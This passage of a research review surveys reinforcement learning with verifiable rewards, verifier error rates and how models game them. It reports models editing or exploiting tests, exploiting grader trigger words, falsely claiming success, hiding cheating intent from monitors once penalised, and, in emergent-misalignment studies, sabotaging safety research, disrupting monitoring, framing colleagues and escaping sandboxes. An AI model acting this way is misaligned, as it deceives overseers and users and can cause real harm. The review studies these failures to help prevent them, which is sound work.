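GPU-hours overstate reinforcement learning's share of the arithmetic. A sampler writes one token at a time, so its GPU spends much of the time moving data instead of calculating. In Khatri and colleagues' standard set-up, 64 of the 80 GPUs only wrote attempts. If Beam's GPUs averaged a quarter of their pre-training speed during reinforcement learning, the ratio of 1.7 would fall to about 0.4 when measured in arithmetic. The chess results count arithmetic operations rather than GPU-hours, so they do not show that Reflection used too much compute for reinforcement learning.

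The ratios also don't measure what the extra training achieved. Reflection promotes Beam for finishing tasks in fewer tokens, and by the company's own figures it scores below the best Chinese models on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work (Marshall, 2026, *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*). No version of Beam with less reinforcement learning is available for comparison.

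### Scores outside the training problems

Khatri and colleagues measured progress on held-out problems from the same collection as the training problems. This makes the curve smoother, but in their runs with small batches, the pass rate on these problems kept rising after scores on other benchmarks had stalled. Larger batches avoided this during the training they ran, and in the largest runs accuracy on AIME 2024 also rose steadily.

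The gap is wider between subjects. Tan and colleagues' training improved scores on several mathematics benchmarks, from school-level problems to AIME, but hardly changed results in programming and science. The larger models became worse at logic puzzles. Cheng and colleagues found that forecasts for coding and planning were less reliable than those for mathematics. They also trained Qwen and Gemma models on the same mathematics problems, and on many other tasks the two models' scores moved in opposite directions, which a curve fitted to one model's mathematics scores could not have predicted.

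As in earlier studies, the effect on pass@k varied with the task. After training, Cheng and colleagues' Qwen model solved more AIME 2024 problems with a single attempt but fewer within 1,024 attempts. On BoxNet, a planning task that the base model rarely solved, the same training raised the score from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024.

The ceiling A applies only to a particular model, recipe and set of problems. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, more compute meant more passes through the same problems. Tan and colleagues found that repeating data up to 25 times did no significant harm, but repeating it 100 times led to overfitting. New problems might raise the ceiling, but neither study measured by how much. Khatri and colleagues leave multi-turn agents to future work. Lambert reports that large developers now train agents across about a million environments.

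## Observations of models that pass the check without doing the task

A developer who trains agents across a million environments cannot inspect every environment's check by hand. Some checks will accept a wrong answer (a *false positive*) or reject a correct one (a *false negative*). Training can teach a model to produce false positives, which is one form of *reward hacking*, or earning the reward without doing the task as intended.

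### How often verifiers are wrong

Programs that compare final answers mostly err by rejecting correct ones. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) report that in mathematics at least 99% of the answers these programs accept are correct, but the programs accept only 86–93% of correct answers. On general science questions, they accept only 35–58% of correct answers. Differences in notation are a common cause of these rejections, since a simple checker may treat "1/2" and "0.5" as different answers.

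*Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) describes a way to find such errors without a human judge. The auditor rewrites the reference answer in a mathematically identical form and gives it to the checker, so any rejection is a mistake. Gupta and Joshi summarise one such audit, in which four configurations of widely used checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewritten answers. Whether a model's answer earns a reward can therefore depend on which checker a laboratory uses.

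Unit tests more often err by accepting wrong code. Models' scores on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, fell by up to 19–29% when researchers expanded its tests 80-fold. On 28.5% of a sample of SWE-bench Verified tasks, an automated attacker found a patch that passed the tests but was known to be wrong. Asking a language model to write better tests did not solve the problem, because 61.9% of its tests rejected even the reference patch.

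Language models that act as judges also tend to accept responses they should reject. On MATH-500, a rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of correct ones, while a language model accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. Some judges approve a response that consists only of a colon. Llama-3-70B wrongly accepted single symbols and stock opening phrases 80.6% of the time on average, and OpenAI's o1 did so 6.0% of the time.

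### What the errors do to training

Suppose a verifier accepts a share a of wrong answers and rejects a share b of correct ones, at random. A correct answer then earns 1 − b on average and a wrong one earns a. The difference is

$$J = 1 - a - b.$$

Random errors shrink the training signal by the factor J, because subtracting the group's average reward removes their other effects. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which adds a further factor. On the MATH-500 figures above, J is 0.90 for the rule-based checker and 0.50 for the language model. In theory, a policy learns more slowly as J falls, learns nothing when J is 0 and gets worse when J is negative.

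Experiments partly support this. When researchers flipped the reward on 40% of questions, which gives J = 0.2, Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72% on MATH-500, compared with 76% with correct rewards. However, this is a lenient test, because some Qwen models improve on MATH-500 even with random rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of the rewards were flipped, even though J was higher, at 0.4.

Real verifiers make errors that follow patterns, which a policy can learn to trigger, unlike random errors. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) added patterned errors to an exact checker. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B to add and subtract decimals, a task simple enough that they could track true accuracy alongside the reward.

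- When the checker rejected correct answers in a common format, the models learned to avoid the format and reached nearly the same accuracy as with a correct checker, only later.
- When it accepted answers that were close to correct, it was accepting almost every wrong answer by about step 50, and accuracy stopped rising.
- When it accepted any answer containing a certain word, the result depended on the word. Accuracy was 85.6% with a correct checker, 64.3% when the word was "Certainly" and 0.6% when it was "python".

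Training favours the word because it earns the reward on every problem, while careful arithmetic earns it only when the result is right. "Certainly" did limited harm because the models put it in front of arithmetic that was still mostly correct. Once every attempt contained it, all the rewards in a group were equal and learning stopped. With "python", the models learned to write imitation code and make up its output. Egashira and colleagues found that training can collapse even if the checker accepts very few wrong answers at the start, so an error rate measured beforehand is a poor predictor of collapse.

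The same thing happens with verifiers that nobody deliberately corrupted. In one run that Gupta and Joshi describe, 94% of a model's outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:", which its judge approved. With another judge, five of ten runs on MATH collapsed, mostly into empty answers. Gaps in unit tests did less harm in one study of short programs. They inflated the training reward, but false positives did not become more common over 800 steps, and accuracy on other problems did not fall. The policy apparently did not learn a general way to exploit the gaps.

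A judge can also give credit for what a response claims about itself rather than for its content. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a model trained by reinforcement learning on science questions, with a language model grading its answers against rubrics. The model had first learned from answers that a teacher wrote to satisfy the rubrics. By step 600 of reinforcement learning, 75.2% of its responses contained phrases asserting their own correctness or compliance. When the researchers told the same judge to give no credit for such claims alone and regraded these responses, the model's overall score fell from 0.830 to 0.404. A model that had started with on-policy distillation used such phrases in only 1.7% of responses, and its score hardly changed under the regrading.

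### Better verifiers and mixed rewards

More accurate checkers improve training less than one would expect from their accuracy. One method uses a small language model to recheck only the answers that the rule-based checker rejects. Gupta and Joshi report that this added 2.6 to 2.8 points and lengthened each training step by 6%. Another verifier was far more accurate than a standard rule-based checker on a fixed set of answers but improved the trained model by only 0.8 points. False negatives mostly slow learning, so correcting them has limited benefit.

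The evidence on judges that a policy can fool is more encouraging but narrow. Fine-tuning a judge to reject strings that had fooled it reduced the average number of false positives during training from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses that researchers had seen. A new search still found strings that fooled the improved judges 9–31% of the time. Developers can also mix rewards, using a verifier that takes little compute for most steps and a trusted one for the rest. In the arithmetic experiments, with a perfect check at every tenth step, learning was delayed but no longer plateaued. Preventing a collapse required a perfect check at every second step, and even then the model kept producing the trigger word.

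Hardening the graders for a set of agentic tasks reduced exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% without lowering the share of tasks solved. But the test used agents that had already been trained, and Gupta and Joshi found no study of how verifier errors affect the training of agents on long tasks.

### Coding agents that exploit their tests

An agent that writes and runs code has more ways to pass a check without doing the task than a model that submits a number. It may edit the tests, recognise the test inputs and return the expected outputs, or interfere with the program that reports the result.

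During training, OpenAI observed models that passed the check without doing the task. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quotes model reasoning that Baker and colleagues at OpenAI published in March 2025. In one excerpt, the model notes that the tests check only a return value, concludes that it can skip the requested simulation, and writes "Let's hack." Such passages let developers detect cheating, but penalising these passages during training can lead a model to keep cheating without revealing its intentions in its written reasoning.

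The evaluation organisation METR found in June 2025 that asking models not to cheat had little effect. In figures that Rogero reproduces, the rate of reward hacking on one task was 80% with the original prompt, 80% when the prompt asked models not to cheat, 70% when it asked them not to reward hack, and 95% when it asked them to use methods the task's designer probably intended. These figures are all multiples of five, which suggests small samples, so the differences may be due to chance.

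Cheating is easier to measure on a task that cannot be passed honestly. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changed the tests of existing programming tasks so that they contradicted the written description. The "one-off" version altered one expected result, and the "conflicting" version added a test that contradicted an existing one. The models were instructed to follow the description, so any program that passed the tests violated that instruction.

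GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off tasks based on SWE-bench and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off tasks based on the contest problems of LiveCodeBench. The models could read and edit the tests and submit up to ten times. Changes to the setting made a large difference:

| Tasks and change (GPT-5) | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicting contest problems, loose prompt replaced by a strict one | 92% | 1% |
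| Conflicting repository tasks, looser prompt replaced by a strict one | 66% | 54% |
| Conflicting repository tasks, option to stop and alert a person | 54% | 9% |

The strict prompt told the model to stop and explain if the tests contradicted the description. It worked less well for OpenAI's o3, which still cheated on 33% of the contest problems. Giving o3 the option to stop reduced its cheating on repository tasks from 49% to 12%, but the same option helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1.

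Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating almost to zero, but it also lowered scores on the original, solvable tasks. Making the tests read-only preserved those scores but left other exploits open, so it mainly helped with models such as Opus 4.1, which usually cheated by editing tests. During training, a developer can let the model read some tests and reserve others for computing the reward, as RLEF did.

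Zhong and colleagues measured how finished models behave, so their results cannot establish whether verifiable rewards caused that behavior. The models had also learned from human-written code, some of it written to satisfy a test. To attribute cheating to the reward, researchers have to compare a model before and after training on exploitable tasks. Yudelson and Ivanov made this comparison for Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120b in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* (June 2026). Both models learned to cheat in training, then cheated much more often than before on ImpossibleBench and other tests they had not trained on. They did not always look for exploits in unfamiliar environments, and often gave up after the first idea.

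Newer models still cheat. *Reward Hacking*, an online digest of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports cheating rates of 37.5% and 20.0% for the model on impossible coding problems in two test conditions, the lowest of the models compared. Rogero cites conflicting reports on whether more capable models cheat more, with exceptions for particular developers' models.

Cheating can also inflate the benchmark scores that developers use to measure progress. In June 2026, the coding company Cursor had a model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max at SWE-bench Pro tasks. The reviewer judged that 63% of the successful attempts had retrieved a known solution instead of working it out. In transcripts of ordinary coding sessions, the research organisation Transluce found frequent false claims of success and attempts to weaken review. It rated nearly 2% of the transcripts as severe.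 These observations can't separate the effect of the reward from the effects of the instructions, the tools and the rest of training.

### Anthropic's training environments in 2026

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes several failures of training rewards. In February, the company discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Claude Mythos Preview. The model had begun to leave notes for "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It had also learned to earn a reward meant to encourage honesty by adding more and more disclaimers.

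By spring, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could check them. It paused changes to them for about a month and flagged more than 10% of those in use for problems including reward hacking, broken tasks and faulty configuration. Human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. The 10% figure counts environments with any defect, so it does not measure the share of attempts that earned a reward by cheating.

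Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had both named their reinforcement learning environments as a source of their agents' misbehaviour. The evidence linking those environments to particular incidents is weaker. In a later assessment of four incidents, Anthropic investigated why Claude Mythos 5 tended to explain away signs that it was on the real internet. The company found no single root cause in training, and the behaviour had not become more common during reinforcement learning runs.

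### Whether cheating spreads beyond coding

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, by MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, published by Anthropic in November 2025, presents evidence that learning to cheat on tests can affect a model's behaviour beyond programming. *Emergent misalignment* means that narrow training on one kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations.

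The researchers first taught a model ways to exploit tests, either by continuing its pre-training on synthetic documents that described the exploits or by describing them in the prompt. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning on coding environments from Anthropic's production training that were vulnerable to these exploits. Finally, they gave it six evaluations unrelated to passing unit tests, including one where it could disrupt a monitoring system and another where it could frame a colleague for misconduct.

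Once the model had learned to cheat, it did badly across these tests. It pretended to share its developers' aims, cooperated with malicious users, reasoned about harmful goals and sabotaged research on AI safety. Ordinary RLHF made it behave well in casual conversation but not in more complex tasks. Three remedies worked:

- preventing the cheating, for example by closing the loopholes;
- safety training with human feedback on a more diverse set of situations;
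- *inoculation prompting*, which means telling the model during training that exploiting the tests is acceptable.

With inoculation prompting, the model still learned to cheat but did not develop the wider misbehaviour. This is probably because cheating with permission does not teach a model that it is the kind of system that breaks rules. Rogero notes that researchers do not have a good understanding of why the method works, and that later work has found gaps in it.

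The set-up used coding environments and reinforcement learning, as ordinary training does, but the researchers supplied the exploits and concentrated on tasks where these worked. According to Yudelson and Ivanov, Anthropic reportedly found it very hard to get Claude to discover exploits without this help. Any model's pre-training data may well include some documents about reward hacking, but in a lower concentration than in this set-up.

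Golechha, Black and Bloom, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (March 2026), repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with four open models and partly reproduced the result. Most runs led to cheating, but the wider misalignment was inconsistent. The models they singled out as most misaligned averaged 4–6% on a combined misalignment score when the exploits came from prompts, and 6–13% when the exploits came from documents. Much of the increase came from a single test, in which one model framed a colleague 65% of the time. Inoculation prompting brought no clear benefit.

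Yudelson and Ivanov did not describe the exploits to their models, which discovered them during training. The models scored close to zero on Anthropic's six tests, except that Kimi K2.5 sometimes failed the monitoring test both before and after training. Broader misalignment did not appear even when prompts called cheating evil while the reward still encouraged it. Supervised fine-tuning on bad examples did make both models misaligned. The researchers' best guess is that the models learned a set of tricks and only a weak general tendency to seek rewards, though they admit that their training may have been too short.

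A second replication found a clearer effect. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on 103 programming problems that had incorrect tests, and described the exploits in the prompt. Misalignment rose as cheating did, and inoculation prompting kept it close to the level of models that had never learned to cheat. They also tried to get the same effect in advance by training the model on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable. The model then spoke favourably of reward hacking, but after learning to cheat it was more misaligned than without the documents, with scores of 0.37 to 0.55 compared with 0.25 to 0.36.

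Teaching a model good character beforehand does not reliably prevent cheating. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) reports that versions of GPT-OSS-20B with such training still learned to cheat when the reward encouraged it.

In the experiment closest to a real run, from August 2026, Anthropic trained a large model on 80 real environments that its staff had found to be exploitable. In simulated security tests, the model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems, and it gave advice on biological weapons to satisfy a grader. Neither the same model before this training nor several public Claude models behaved this badly in the simulations. This comparison is good evidence that training on exploitable tasks can cause serious misbehaviour. But Anthropic had gathered the faulty environments into one mixture, so the experiment does not show how much harm a few of them do in a normal run.

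These results fit *reward-seeking* better than general malice. OpenAI uses this term for a model that forms a representation of its grader and adapts its behaviour to what it predicts the grader will reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) found that models trained to cheat responded more strongly to information about a grader's preferences, even when that information did not mention the exploits they had learned. Such a model could do well in safety tests that don't reward misbehaviour, so the low scores in Yudelson and Ivanov's experiment are only limited reassurance.

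### Rewards that pay for guessing

A model can also earn an undeserved reward by guessing. Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and the model has a probability p of being right. A guess earns p on average and "I don't know" earns 0, so guessing has the higher expected reward whenever p is above 0.

GRPO shows the same bias in each group. If seven of eight attempts abstain and one guesses correctly, the guess gets an advantage of +2.65 and each abstention gets −0.38. If the guess is wrong, all eight rewards are 0 and nothing changes. Training can therefore only make guessing more likely.

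Damani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add a score for confidence. In their method, RLCR, the model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. If c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = c - (q - c)^2.$$

The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of the accuracy of forecasts. Averaging over the two outcomes gives

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

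The best confidence to report is therefore q = p, the true chance of being right. The reward is then p², so the model still gets the highest reward by choosing the answer most likely to be correct.

| Chance of being right | Right-or-wrong reward for a guess | RLCR, true confidence | RLCR, claiming certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.01 | −0.80 |
| 30% | 0.30 | 0.09 | −0.40 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.80 |

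Abstaining with zero confidence earns 0 under either reward. A guess with an accurate confidence still earns slightly more on average, so RLCR teaches a model to answer with low confidence rather than abstain. The user can then ignore answers below a chosen confidence. A developer could encourage abstaining by giving it a fixed reward. If that reward were 0.25, for example, answering would earn more on average only when the model was more than 50% likely to be right.

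Damani and colleagues report that ordinary reinforcement learning made models' confidence less accurate, while RLCR made it much more accurate, even on kinds of questions outside the training data, and kept answer accuracy about as high. This comparison is stronger evidence that the reward causes the effect than observations of overconfident public models. RLCR still depends on the verifier. If a checker randomly rejects 10% of correct answers, a model that is certain of its answer will learn to report 90% confidence.

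A single confidence score is of little use when several answers are plausible. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) therefore had Qwen3-8B give several answers at once, each with its own confidence. The reward is the number of correct answers minus the average squared error of the confidences. In one of their examples, the model suggests tuberculosis at 40%, pneumonia at 30% and bronchitis at 30%. If only tuberculosis is correct, the reward is 1 − (0.36 + 0.09 + 0.09)/3 = 0.82. If all three are wrong, it is −0.11.

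On a set of medical cases, this method found 0.77 correct diagnoses per case using less than half the tokens of three separate answers from a model trained with ordinary RLCR, which found 0.65. But its first diagnosis was right less often (43% against 55%). On short programming problems, the first answer improved from 27% to 48%. Puri and colleagues also report better calibration for the set of answers. Whether several answers are better than one therefore depends on how the user will act on them.

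### The comparison with RLHF

RLHF also trains a model against an imperfect measure. If labelers prefer answers that agree with them, the reward model will reward flattery, and if they associate detail with quality, it will reward length. Answers grew longer for this reason in both *AIPO* and the chat experiments of Lanchantin and colleagues. Tülu 3's general scores fell when a weak KL penalty let the policy over-optimise its verifiable reward.

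A learned reward can also favour something nobody thought to check. In 2026, OpenAI traced its models' frequent mentions of goblins to a reward model for a "Nerdy" personality, which gave higher scores to answers that mentioned such creatures. Rogero recounts that OpenAI then trained later models on some of these answers, which reinforced the pattern.

In mathematics, verifiable rewards are more accurate than reward models. InstructGPT's reward models predicted labelers' choices about 70% of the time, whereas at least 99% of the mathematics answers accepted by the rule-based checkers in Gupta and Joshi's survey were correct. This advantage shrinks when tests miss errors, and it may disappear when a language model judges the answers, because it can reward confident claims much as a reward model rewards a pleasing style.

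The failures also differ in how easily people notice them. A user can see that an answer is too long or too flattering, though they may welcome the flattery. A program that passes its tests by recognising their inputs looks finished until someone runs it on other data. A developer can often expose such a program with a new test, but no single test can show whether people liked an answer for the right reasons.
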